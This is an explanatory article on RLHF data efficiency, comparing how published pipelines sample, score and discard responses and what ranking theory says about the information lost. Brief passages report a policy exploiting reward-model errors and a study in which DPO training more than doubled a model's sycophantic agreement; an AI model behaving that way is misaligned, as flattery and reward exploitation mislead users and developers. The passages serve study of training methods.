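# Data efficiency in RLHF: why most sampled responses are discarded and what it costs to use them all

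## How sampled responses become training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgments of its answers. It suits tasks such as writing a helpful reply or a readable summary, where nobody can write down a formula for success but people can tell a better attempt from a worse one. The idea predates chatbots. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies a reward after each action. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced that reward with a human overseer's comparisons of short stretches of an agent's behaviour. One goal was to ask the overseer as few questions as possible.

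With language models, people compare responses, each of which is a complete answer to a prompt. The model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a different response each time. Training pipelines sample N responses to a prompt and learn from the differences in quality, but many train on only two of them.

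### From prompt to trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three-step recipe behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. In the first step, people wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and a pretrained model learned to imitate them. In the second, labellers ranked sampled responses to about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings to predict labellers' preferences as a numerical score for any response. In the third, the policy (the language model being trained) generated new responses to about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored them without further human labelling, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) made high-scoring responses more probable. The recipe therefore samples responses at two stages, first for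 people to rank and then, throughout reinforcement learning, for the reward model to score.

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the labellers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, warn that a policy trained on its scores alone may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's errors. Trainers guard against this with a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the policy maximizes the average of

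$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the response, and the constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the policy pays for drifting.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Labellers report which of two responses they prefer, and the reward model has to produce numbers. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. It assumes that each response has an underlying score and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

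$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference of zero into a chance of 50% and a large positive difference into near certainty.

For example, a prompt might have five responses, A to E, with scores of 2.0, 1.2, 1.0, 0.4 and −0.6. These allow ten comparisons. The table shows the probability under the Bradley-Terry model, in percent, that a labeller prefers the response in the row to the one in the column.

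| | B (1.2) | C (1.0) | D (0.4) | E (−0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A (2.0)** | 69 | 73 | 83 | 93 |
| **B (1.2)** | | 55 | 69 | 86 |
| **C (1.0)** | | | 65 | 83 |
| **D (0.4)** | | | | 73 |

A labeller will almost always put A above E, but is about equally likely to prefer B or C. Adding ten to all five scores would leave the table unchanged, because comparisons depend only on the differences between scores. E's negative score therefore doesn't mean it is a bad answer in absolute terms. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by convention, so they shifted the scores to make the average for answers written by their labellers zero.

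In real training the scores are unknown and the labels come first. Each label yields a preference pair: a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The reward model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, learns by minimizing the average over all pairs of

$$L_{\text{RM}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the label. With the scores above, a label that puts A over E gives a loss of 0.07, since the model already gave that label a high probability. The opposite label would give a loss of 2.67, and training on it would push the two scores towards each other.

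*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes through the derivation in detail. For any given reward, the drift-penalized objective has an exact best policy, and one can rearrange its formula to express the reward in terms of that policy. The reward then has two parts. One is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the best policy makes the response than the reference model does. The other is a correction for the prompt, and computing it would mean summing over every response the model could possibly give, which is far too many. But the correction depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share it, so it cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other, and the Bradley-Terry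 probability needs nothing more than that difference. What remains is the implicit score, a constant times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of a response:

$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with implicit scores in place of the reward model's:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

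Before the first update the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit score is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes response A twice as probable as it was under the reference model, A's implicit score rises to about 0.07. Each update pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and pushes harder on pairs that the implicit scores still rank incorrectly.

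Suppose DPO trains on A and E alone. Responses B, C and D then have no effect on the loss. Neither does how much better A is than E, because the loss uses only their order. The loss also falls whenever A becomes more probable relative to E, even if both become less probable. Lambert describes this as a common outcome, with the rejected response falling further. Some researchers have suggested that the lost probability moves to responses outside the training data, though Lambert calls the practical effect poorly understood.

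### Why one pair became the standard unit

Both losses take two responses at a time, so a dataset of pairs works as is. Both also extend to longer rankings through the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining item, and group-wise losses use several responses to a prompt together. Lambert notes that practitioners use the Plackett-Luce form of DPO far less than the pairwise one.

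The other reason is that labellers who score items one at a time use the scale in very different ways, so one person's 4 may be another's 3. In an annotation study of aesthetic judgments, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. When annotators compared items in pairs, each annotator's ranking correlated with the group consensus at between 0.777 and 0.923, against 0.714 to 0.870 for individual scores. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, also found a significant advantage for comparison, with the same total number of annotations, when people judged how positive or negative words and phrases were.

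Neither study used chatbot answers, and the two ranges in the aesthetic study overlap a good deal. The second study is also better evidence for comparison in general than for pairwise comparison in particular. Its annotators saw four items at a time and picked the best and the worst, which determines five of the six pairwise comparisons. Comparisons are also noisy. The labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

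According to Lambert, the most common practice for pipelines that collect scores or longer rankings is to reduce them to a chosen and a rejected response and discard how much better the chosen one was. In the five-response example, the best-versus-worst pair is A–E, and a best-versus-random pair joins A to any one of the other four. Either choice keeps two of the five responses and one of the ten comparisons. The second fraction can overstate how much information is lost, because the ten comparisons are not independent. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from the same prompt were so strongly correlated that their reward model overfitted when they shuffled them into the dataset as separate examples.

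### Three points at which a response can drop out

A pipeline can discard a response before anyone has labelled it. Suppose the model generates five responses, A to E, but the labelling interface has room for only two, and the software picks B and D. The pipeline then discards A, C and E unlabelled, and nobody learns that A was the best response and E the worst. The software cannot choose the best and worst responses deliberately at this stage because none of them has a score yet. A random draw would pick that pair one time in ten. To do better, the pipeline needs an estimate of quality that takes less work than labelling, such as the scores of an earlier reward model.

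The pipeline can also drop responses after a person, an AI judge or a reward model has labelled or scored all five responses, storing only some of them for training. Building a dataset of best-versus-worst pairs works this way. So does rejection sampling, in which a reward model scores the sampled responses and the policy then learns to imitate only the top ones. Lambert reports that successful versions have sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt, or more. A pipeline that keeps only the best of 30 sets aside 29 scored responses. A later project could still use that information if someone saved the scores.

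The last opportunity to discard a response comes at the gradient update, which changes the policy's parameters. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write the update for many training methods as a sum over responses, each with a weight they call the gradient coefficient. A positive weight makes the response more probable, a negative weight makes it less probable, and a response with a weight of zero contributes nothing to the update.

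Zero weights can be deliberate. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) proposes generating n responses to a prompt (n counts preference pairs elsewhere) and updating the policy on a smaller number m, chosen so that their rewards vary as much as possible. With the five responses above and m set to two, that rule picks A and E. Zero weights can also result from how the weights are calculated. Some reinforcement learning methods weight each response by how far its reward lies above or below the average for its group, which is all the responses to the same prompt. If every response in the group earns the same reward, every weight is zero. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a group has still used its full generation budget.

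Dropping responses after scoring can be hard to distinguish from dropping them at the update, because reinforcement learning generates, scores and trains in one continuous loop and may never store a dataset. The difference is in timing, since a dataset is filtered once, before training starts, while reinforcement learning filters newly generated responses at every step.

### Three costs

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* describes that loop as generate, evaluate and update. The resources needed to generate responses, label or score them, and train on them do not increase in proportion to one another. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* explains that generation splits easily across many processors and needs relatively little memory, whereas an update must hold the optimizer state at full precision and synchronize gradients and parameters across devices.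 Hardware that can easily generate another response may therefore be poorly suited to training on it. According to *GroupDPO* (2026), memory is also the main obstacle for group-wise losses, because a straightforward implementation computes gradients through all the responses in a group at once.

The price of labelling depends mostly on who does it. Lambert estimates that a single piece of human preference data costs about one US dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while feedback from a strong AI model costs less than one cent. The price also depends on the format, since scoring five responses one at a time takes five judgments and comparing every possible pair takes ten.

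The memory and compute needed for training vary with the method. PPO keeps four models in memory together, as Wang and colleagues note: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that estimates future reward. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and can compute the reference probabilities in advance. Lambert cites the records of Olmo 3 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Trying a full set of learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each run. An extended reinforcement learning run later used 224 GPUs for 21 days, but that figure includes generating responses as well as training on them.

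In the five-response example, a pipeline that scores everything and then stores only the pair A–E generates five responses, scores five and trains on two. If it instead picks two responses before any are scored and labels only those, it generates five, scores two and trains on two. A pipeline that trains on the whole set generates, scores and trains on all five.

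## Published pipelines: how many responses each one keeps

OpenAI established RLHF for language models in projects that trained on every response people judged. Keeping a single pair became common in 2023, when AI judges made it cheap to score several responses and DPO needed only two. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe keeping pairs for DPO and whole groups of responses for reinforcement learning.

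### Reward models trained on every labelled response

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to continue passages from books in a given style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Their labellers saw four responses to each prompt and picked the best. A labeller has to read the prompt however many responses follow it, so showing four reduces the amount of prompt reading per response.

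The reward model learned from each pick as a single choice among four. If the labeller picked response $b$, the loss was

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3}e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

With only two responses, this formula reduces to the pairwise loss. All four scores appear in the denominator, so one pick changes all of them. Suppose the four responses are A to D from the earlier example, with scores of 2.0, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.4. The model gives A a 50% chance of winning. If the labeller picks A, the update raises A's score and lowers the other three, B's the most because B was the most likely alternative. The pick shows the result of three of the six pairwise comparisons, but not the order of B, C and D.

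These labels were noisy. On four-way choices, where random guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries. Even so, 5,000 choices were enough for good results on the style tasks, while summarization took 60,000.

To collect comparisons faster for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers four to nine responses to each prompt. Labellers first rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked the responses from best to worst, and the instructions encouraged ties between responses that seemed equally good. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36.

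When Ouyang and colleagues broke such rankings into pairs, shuffled all the pairs into one dataset and trained on it for a single pass, the reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted the training labels at the expense of its accuracy on new ones. Overfitting usually comes from training on the same examples repeatedly. Although each comparison appeared only once, each of the K responses in a ranking appeared in K−1 comparisons, so with nine responses one pass could update the model on the same text eight times. The comparisons within a ranking are also strongly correlated.

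The remedy was to keep all the comparisons from a prompt together as one element of a training batch. The model scores each response once, and the loss averages over the pairs:

$$L=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The sum runs over every pair in the ranking, with $w$ the preferred response and $l$ the other. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. One pass over the data no longer made the model overfit, and both its accuracy and its loss on held-out data improved greatly. Training also needed much less computation, because the model processed each response once instead of up to eight times. A batch of 64 prompts could hold up to 2,304 comparisons. Further passes over the data still quickly made the model worse, whereas changing the learning rate by up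 to half made little difference.

In the best-known early pipeline, the developers dropped only tied comparisons and trained on the rest. The overfitting came from how they had arranged the comparisons, not from how many there were. They also did not select among responses in the reinforcement learning stage that followed.

### Two responses by design

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta used a different format for its open chat models. Annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses. To make the responses differ, the developers sampled them from two versions of the model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. They showed only two mainly to collect the widest range of prompts. They considered other formats worth trying but left them for future work.

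A pair in this dataset carries more than an order. Annotators also marked how much better the chosen response was, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure", and the developers subtracted a margin $m$ inside the loss:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

The margin is larger for clearer preferences. With a margin of 1, the reward model has to score the chosen response one point higher to get the same loss that equal scores would give without a margin. The margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses clearly differed. That model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the helpfulness test pairs they had marked "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those in the lowest category. People also agreed with one another more often on clear-cut pairs. This favours pipelines that keep the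 best and worst of several responses, since their labels should be more reliable, though the model may learn less from easy pairs.

Meta collected more than a million of these comparisons, with no extra responses to discard. It discarded responses later, during rejection sampling, when it kept only the best of K responses from the largest model. Meta justified this with a plot showing that the best response's score kept rising as the number of responses per prompt grew to 100, while the median score stayed the same. Later training added PPO, which generated one response per prompt and trained on it.

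Up to the third version of the chat model, the developers also left the top responses from earlier rounds out of training. Version 3 was trained only on version 2's responses, and it became worse at writing rhyming lines in poems. The developers saw considerable improvement once they added the top responses from all earlier rounds. They published no figures, so the evidence for the value of discarded responses is anecdotal.

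### From four scored responses to one pair

AI judges made labelling cheaper. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) sent each of 63,967 prompts to four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, so that the responses would differ in style and quality. GPT-4 then read the four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The dataset contains 255,864 scored responses.

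UltraFeedback trained its own reward model, UltraRM, on 340,025 pairs from the dataset, an average of 5.3 per prompt out of a possible six. It also added a margin to the loss, based on the difference between the two responses' scores. For some of the older datasets it mixed in, it took at most five random pairs per post to keep the model from overfitting to particular prompts. This is a blunter solution to the problem Ouyang and colleagues had met, because it limits repetition by leaving out comparisons.

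*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) reduced the four responses to one pair. The Hugging Face team wanted to train a small chat model without human labels. They averaged GPT-4's scores for each response, took the highest-scoring one as chosen and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. They chose a random response over the lowest-scoring one "to encourage diversity and make the DPO objective more challenging". A random pick is as likely to be the second-best response as the worst, and the second-best is harder to tell from the best.

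The resulting dataset has about 61,100 training pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), whose experiments still use it. UltraRM trained on more than five times as many pairs from the same collection of responses. The recipe was quick to run, with training typically taking two to four hours on 16 GPUs. Zephyr, with 7 billion parameters, scored 7.34 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, against 6.86 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. These results explain why others copied the recipe, but we can't tell from them whether using the two discarded responses would have helped.

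The discarded responses may have made the scores of the kept ones more accurate, because GPT-4 scored all four together and could use each as a reference point for the others. Cui and colleagues recommend rating several responses at once for this reason. On one benchmark of human preferences, UltraRM was 65.2% accurate when trained on these scores and 62.0% accurate when trained on overall scores that GPT-4 had given one response at a time. But the first set of scores also came from four separate criteria, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from scoring the responses together.

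*SimPO* (2024) introduced a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and tested it in two settings. One used the UltraFeedback data unchanged. In the other, the researchers kept only the prompts and had the model to be trained generate five responses to each, so that the data would resemble the model's own output. The reward model PairRM scored the five responses, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response.

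This is the best-versus-worst pair that Tunstall and colleagues had decided against. *SimPO* describes the procedure without giving a reason for choosing this pair or leaving out the other three responses. It reports that a stronger reward model led to significantly better results, which suggests that accurate scores matter when only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses are kept. It also encourages other researchers to adopt its settings so that comparisons between methods are fairer, and such advice helps a convention last whatever its merits. In 2026, *GroupDPO* still included a DPO baseline that pairs the highest-reward sample with the lowest.

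### Recent recipes

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The number of responses per prompt varies by training stage. In the imitation stage of the reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, the developers generated up to 16 responses to some coding prompts and removed those that failed test cases, which could leave several correct responses to the same prompt.

For the DPO stage, the developers generated exactly two responses to each of 200,000 prompts. The chosen response came from Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and the rejected one came from a much weaker model with 0.6 billion. They scored neither response, relying instead on delta learning, the idea that a useful difference between two responses matters more than the quality of either. Their previous pipeline had used an AI judge to rate responses from a varied pool of models, but too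 few openly available models showed their reasoning to form such a pool.

An experiment supported this choice. Training a development version of the model to imitate the stronger model's responses lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5. Training it with DPO to prefer those responses to the weaker model's raised the average to 72.9. A poor response can therefore be useful as a contrast, even when imitating the better response does not improve the model. The experiment did not test whether adding a third or fourth response would help.

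Olmo 3 Instruct, the version without extended reasoning, uses a broader mixture. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. The Olmo developers found that the first two sources complemented each other. Skipping the judge may make the model more sycophantic, however. In the same study, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO, and training on delta-learning pairs alone produced a higher rate than training on judged pairs alone.

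In reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 trains on whole groups of responses. The developers remove any group whose rewards are all identical, because it would not affect the update, and keep sampling until the batch is full. Before training the 7-billion-parameter Think model, they also generated eight responses to each prompt, only to measure its difficulty, and removed the prompts that the model answered correctly more than five times.

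*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes a pipeline that keeps all 16 responses the policy generates per prompt but limits the number of comparisons between them. A generative reward model compares two responses at a time, writing out their strengths and weaknesses before scoring them. Comparing every pair would take 120 calls to this model per prompt, which the developers considered a prohibitive amount of computation. They instead arranged the responses in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16 calls. With five responses, the comparisons would be A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and E–A.

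Each response appears in two comparisons, once in first position and once in second, which reduces the effect of any bias towards one position. Its base reward is the average of the two helpfulness scores it receives, with an adjustment when the judge gives both responses in a comparison the same score. The developers then add a bonus or penalty based on the response's length relative to the rest of the group, so even a middling response helps determine what counts as long. Responses became 30% less verbose during training without losing accuracy.

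The weakness of a circle is that a response's score may depend on which two neighbours it was given. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a later report that follows a similar recipe with the same kind of judge, returns to comparing all pairs of responses to each prompt. The stated reason is to ensure a high-quality training signal, whereas the earlier report chose the circle to save computation.

### The pipelines side by side

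The numbers in the table are per prompt.

| Pipeline and stage | Sampled (N) | Labelled or scored | Trained on | Where responses drop out | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, reward model | 4 | 4, by picking the best | 4 | Nowhere | Spreads the effort of reading the prompt |
| Ouyang and colleagues, reward model | 4–9 | All, by ranking | All, except tied comparisons | Nowhere | Faster collection of comparisons |
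| *Llama 2*, reward model | 2 | 2 | 2 | Nowhere | More varied prompts |
| *Llama 2*, rejection sampling | K | K | 1 | After scoring | The best of K scores higher than a typical response |
| Cui and colleagues, reward model | 4 | 4 | Up to 4 | No routine selection | Variety among responses |
| Tunstall and colleagues, DPO | 4 | 4 | 2: best and random | After scoring | Diversity and a harder objective |
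| *SimPO*, setting with new responses | 5 | 5 | 2: best and worst | After scoring | None given |
| *Olmo 3*, Think model, DPO | 2 | 0 | 2 | Nowhere | Contrast between a strong and a weak model |
| *Olmo 3*, Think model, reinforcement learning | Group | Group | Group, unless all rewards are equal | At the update | Equal rewards give no gradient |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano*, RLHF | 16 | 16, in 16 comparisons | 16 | Nowhere | All 120 comparisons would cost too much |
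| *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, RLHF | Group | Group, in all pairs | Group | Nowhere | High-quality training signal |

### Is discarding most responses typical?

The preference dataset in *SimPO* leaves out three in five of its responses, and is the only one in the table to leave out a majority. Zephyr's leaves out exactly half. The first two OpenAI pipelines and UltraRM used all or nearly all of their responses. Llama 2's preference data and Olmo 3 Think's DPO data had no extra responses to leave out.

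Rejection sampling is a much clearer example of discarding most responses. Lambert reports that successful versions sample 10 to 30 responses, so if only the best one is kept, 90% to 97% of them never become training examples.

The loss looks larger if we count comparisons instead of responses. Zephyr's dataset keeps one of six possible comparisons per prompt, and *SimPO*'s keeps one of ten. Even Nemotron 3 Nano uses only 16 of 120, but the other 104 were never judged. In the two DPO datasets, however, a judge had already scored every response, so the developers could have used the extra comparisons without further labelling.

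Reinforcement learning can also waste many responses, but for a different reason. *Olmo 3* describes an earlier method of filling batches that generated a group of responses for each of three times as many prompts as the batch would use, so up to two-thirds of the groups could go unused. But dropping a group whose rewards are all equal loses no information about which response is better.

It is therefore fair to call discarding responses typical of rejection sampling and of building DPO datasets from several scored responses, but not of RLHF as a whole. The description fits least well where developers train a reward model on human rankings or use every response in a group for reinforcement learning.

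Even this conclusion rests on a small and uneven sample. Closed laboratories publish little about how they train their current models, and the recent recipes in the table come from two developers, the Allen Institute for AI and NVIDIA. Developers mostly justify their choices with brief design arguments, and their experiments tend to address related questions. The InstructGPT experiment tests two ways of arranging the same comparisons, the Olmo 3 experiment compares training by imitation with training by contrast, and *SimPO* compares a weaker reward model with a stronger one. None of the three varies how many responses the model trains on while holding the prompts and scores fixed.

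## Statistical theory: what a ranking teaches beyond one pair

Developers can use statistical theory to estimate how much information they lose by keeping only one pair of responses. Given a formula for how people rank responses based on underlying scores, they can calculate how precisely people's labels could determine those scores.

### Rankings as repeated choices

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best of K responses, then the best of the K−1 that remain, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its score. If $y_1$ is the top-ranked response and $y_K$ the last, the probability of the whole ranking is

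$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r(x,y_j)}}{\sum_{i=j}^{K}e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

With two responses, the formula has only one factor and becomes the Bradley-Terry model. Training on rankings means minimizing the negative logarithm of this probability.

In the five-response example, the labeller has a 48% chance of picking A first. The chance of then picking B from the remaining four is 41%, the chance of picking C from the remaining three is 57%, and the chance of picking D over E is 73%. Multiplying these gives an 8% chance of the order A, B, C, D, E. That is the most likely of the 120 possible orders, but a labeller whose choices follow the model will still produce a different one more than nine times in ten.

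Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, describe an equivalent procedure that works like a race. Each response draws one random finishing time, and a higher score makes an early finish more likely. The responses are ranked in the order they finish.

### How much information a ranking contains

Fisher information measures how strongly the probability of a label depends on small changes in the scores. The more information each label carries, the fewer labels one needs to estimate the scores to a given precision. For a set of responses, Fisher information is a matrix with one diagonal entry per response, and its trace is the sum of those entries. The trace for a ranking takes a few lines to calculate.

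Consider a single choice among $m$ responses, where $p_i$ is the probability of picking response $i$. If the labeller picks it, the log-probability of that choice rises at a rate of $1-p_i$ as the response's score increases. If the labeller picks another response, the log-probability falls at a rate of $p_i$. The diagonal entry for response $i$ is the average of the squared rates:

$$p_i(1-p_i)^2+(1-p_i)p_i^2=p_i(1-p_i)$$

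Adding these entries gives $1-\sum_i p_i^2$. If all the scores are equal, every $p_i$ is $1/m$, and the choice contributes $1-1/m$. A ranking of K responses consists of a choice among K, a choice among K−1, and so on down to a choice between two. The information from successive choices adds up:

$$\sum_{m=2}^{K}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)=K-H_K,\qquad H_K=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K$$

$H_K$ is the K-th harmonic number. A single pair gives 0.5. A ranking of five gives 4/5 + 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2, or about 2.72, which is as much as 5.4 independent pairs. Pairs are independent here if they share no responses and the labeller judges each one separately.

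| Responses ranked (K) | Comparisons in the ranking | Information (K − H_K) | Equivalent number of independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.92 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.72 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 36 | 6.17 | 12.3 |

These figures were calculated, not measured in an experiment, and they hold only as far as the Plackett-Luce model does. They suggest that counting comparisons greatly exaggerates the value of a long ranking. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons but only a third as much information as 36 separate pairs.

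A ranking nevertheless needs fewer responses than separate pairs do. Separate pairs would take about 11 responses to match a ranking of five, and about 25 to match a ranking of nine. If generating responses costs more than judging them, ranking a few together is the better choice. If judging costs more, the choice depends on how much longer a ranking takes than a pair.

Hajek and colleagues found the same quantity in a different way. They considered many users who each rank a few items from a large collection, such as films, and derived a lower bound on the error of any unbiased estimate of the items' scores. The bound contains a factor of $1-H_K/K$ for each item a user ranks, which comes to $K-H_K$ for the whole ranking.

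The figure of 2.72 assumes, for convenience, that all scores are equal, which makes every comparison a coin flip. With the unequal scores of the running example, the information in the ranking falls to about 2.2. The information in pairs also falls, to an average of 0.35 for a pair drawn at random from the same five responses, so the ranking gives about as much information as six such pairs. If a developer had decided in advance to compare A with E, the label would give only 0.13, because A was nearly certain to win. A comparison between B and C would give almost 0.5.

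### Why comparisons from one ranking overlap

Ten independent comparisons would give total information of 5, whereas a ranking of five responses gives 2.72 because the ten comparisons it implies are not independent. If we model the ranking as a race and A happens to draw a fast time, A beats B, C, D and E all at once, so those four wins partly reflect the same luck.

If three responses, A, B and C, have equal scores, A beats each of the others half the time, so it would win two independent comparisons with probability 1/4. In a single ranking, A wins both comparisons when it comes first, which has probability 1/3. The correlation between the two results is therefore 1/3. Such correlations helped cause the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues fixed by keeping each prompt's comparisons together.

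According to Hajek and colleagues, comparisons taken from one ranking are independent if they do not share a response. Five responses allow two such comparisons, for example A–B and C–D, and nine allow four. Keeping only independent comparisons would simplify the statistical analysis but discard more than half of the information in a ranking of five.

Counting outcomes also shows the redundancy. Ten unrestricted comparisons could turn out in 1,024 ways, but only 120 of them form a ranking, because a ranking rules out cycles such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. One ranking of five can therefore convey at most $\log_2 120$, or 6.9, bits, while ten separate comparisons could convey ten. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses limits of this kind to compare the questions an annotator could be asked. The 6.9-bit limit is higher than the 5.4 pairs in the table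 because bits measure everything an answer might convey, while Fisher information measures only what narrows down the scores.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Developers can fit the Plackett-Luce model directly to rankings, or split each ranking into pairs and use the Bradley-Terry loss, as Ouyang and colleagues did. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on teaching robots from preferences, notes that splitting keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking. The pairwise loss treats correlated comparisons as independent, so one might expect it to converge to the wrong scores.

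Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that it does not. They assumed that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features of the prompt and response. This amounts to training only the last layer of a reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that, with pairs, the task is then logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

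Zhu and colleagues showed that both methods converge on the true weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of the pair-splitting method is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{M}}$$

where $M$ is the number of rankings. Four times as many rankings halve this limit. The error is an average over the kinds of comparison in the dataset, so the guarantee does not cover responses unlike any that people compared.

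The corresponding limit for the full Plackett-Luce likelihood has an extra factor of $K^4$ under the square root, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose proof. With enough data, the full likelihood gives estimates with the smallest variance that any such method can achieve, and estimates from pairs vary more. In simulations with three features, rankings of four or nine items, and between 10 and 500 samples, the full likelihood produced smaller errors than pairs did, and its advantage was greater with nine items than with four.

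One can estimate the size of that advantage by putting equal scores into their variance formula. After splitting, a ranking of K responses is worth

$$\frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}$$

independent pairs. That comes to 3.6 for four responses, 5.0 for five and 10.8 for nine, compared with 3.8, 5.4 and 12.3 for the full likelihood. Splitting therefore loses about 6% of the information in a ranking of four, 8% in a ranking of five and 12% in a ranking of nine. These losses are small beside the loss from training on one ordinary pair and discarding the rest. For a developer with a ranking of five, the decision to use the whole ranking matters far more than the choice of loss.

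Zhu and colleagues kept the features fixed, whereas language model developers usually train the whole network, which can memorize individual responses. Their proof shows that splitting rankings into pairs does not bias the estimates in a simple model with plenty of data, but it reveals little about how a large network behaves when trained on the same response in eight different pairs. It therefore doesn't contradict the overfitting in InstructGPT.

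### Seeing only the winner

Some interfaces ask people to pick the best response and leave the others unordered. This pick is the first choice in a ranking, so the calculation above includes its value. With equal scores, that value is $1-1/K$, which is 0.5 for a pair and 0.8 for five responses. It stays below 1 however many responses the labeller reads, so the pick is always worth less than two independent pairs.

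Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, proved a related result about search. In their problem, a learner has a collection of items and wants to find one that is nearly the best. In each round it chooses $k$ items and observes the winner, which the Plackett-Luce model determines at random. The number of rounds it needs grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\text{number of items}}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

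where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated shortfall in quality and $\delta$ the tolerated chance of failure. The set size $k$ does not appear, so showing ten items at a time gives no faster rate than showing two. Saha and Gopalan explain that a larger set tests more items together, but each item also faces more competition for first place, and the two effects cancel out. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reaches the same conclusion for a learner that wants to put the whole collection in order.

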